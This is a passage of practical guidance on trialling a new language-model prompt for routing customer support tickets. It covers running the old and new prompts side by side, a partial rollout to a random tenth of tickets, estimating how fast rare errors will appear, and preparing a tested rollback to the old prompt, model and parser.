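Live tickets contain cases that no test set includes, so the last part of the test uses live tickets. To avoid any risk to customers, the shop can start by running both prompts on every incoming ticket and acting only on the original prompt's answer. Staff then label the tickets on which the two prompts disagree, which also adds new data to the comparison.

After that, the program can send a random 10% of tickets through the new prompt alone. Nobody has labelled these tickets yet, but the shop can watch how many go to the tray, how many fall into each of the five categories, and how often one team passes a ticket to another. The shop should decide beforehand which results will end the trial.

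A gradual release reveals common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. If the shop sends 100 of its 1,000 daily tickets through the new prompt, and on average two of those 100 report an unrecognised charge, the new prompt will handle about 14 such reports in a week. If it sends half of them to the billing team, somebody will probably notice. If it misroutes one in 20, there will probably be at most one misrouted report that week.

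The shop should be able to roll back with a single setting that restores the old prompt together with its model version and parser. It has to try this setting before the trial starts, because restoring the prompt alone may not help if the program now expects a new field. It also needs to check the old model's shutdown date. If the provider retires that model during the trial, the old prompt will have to run on a model nobody has tested it with.
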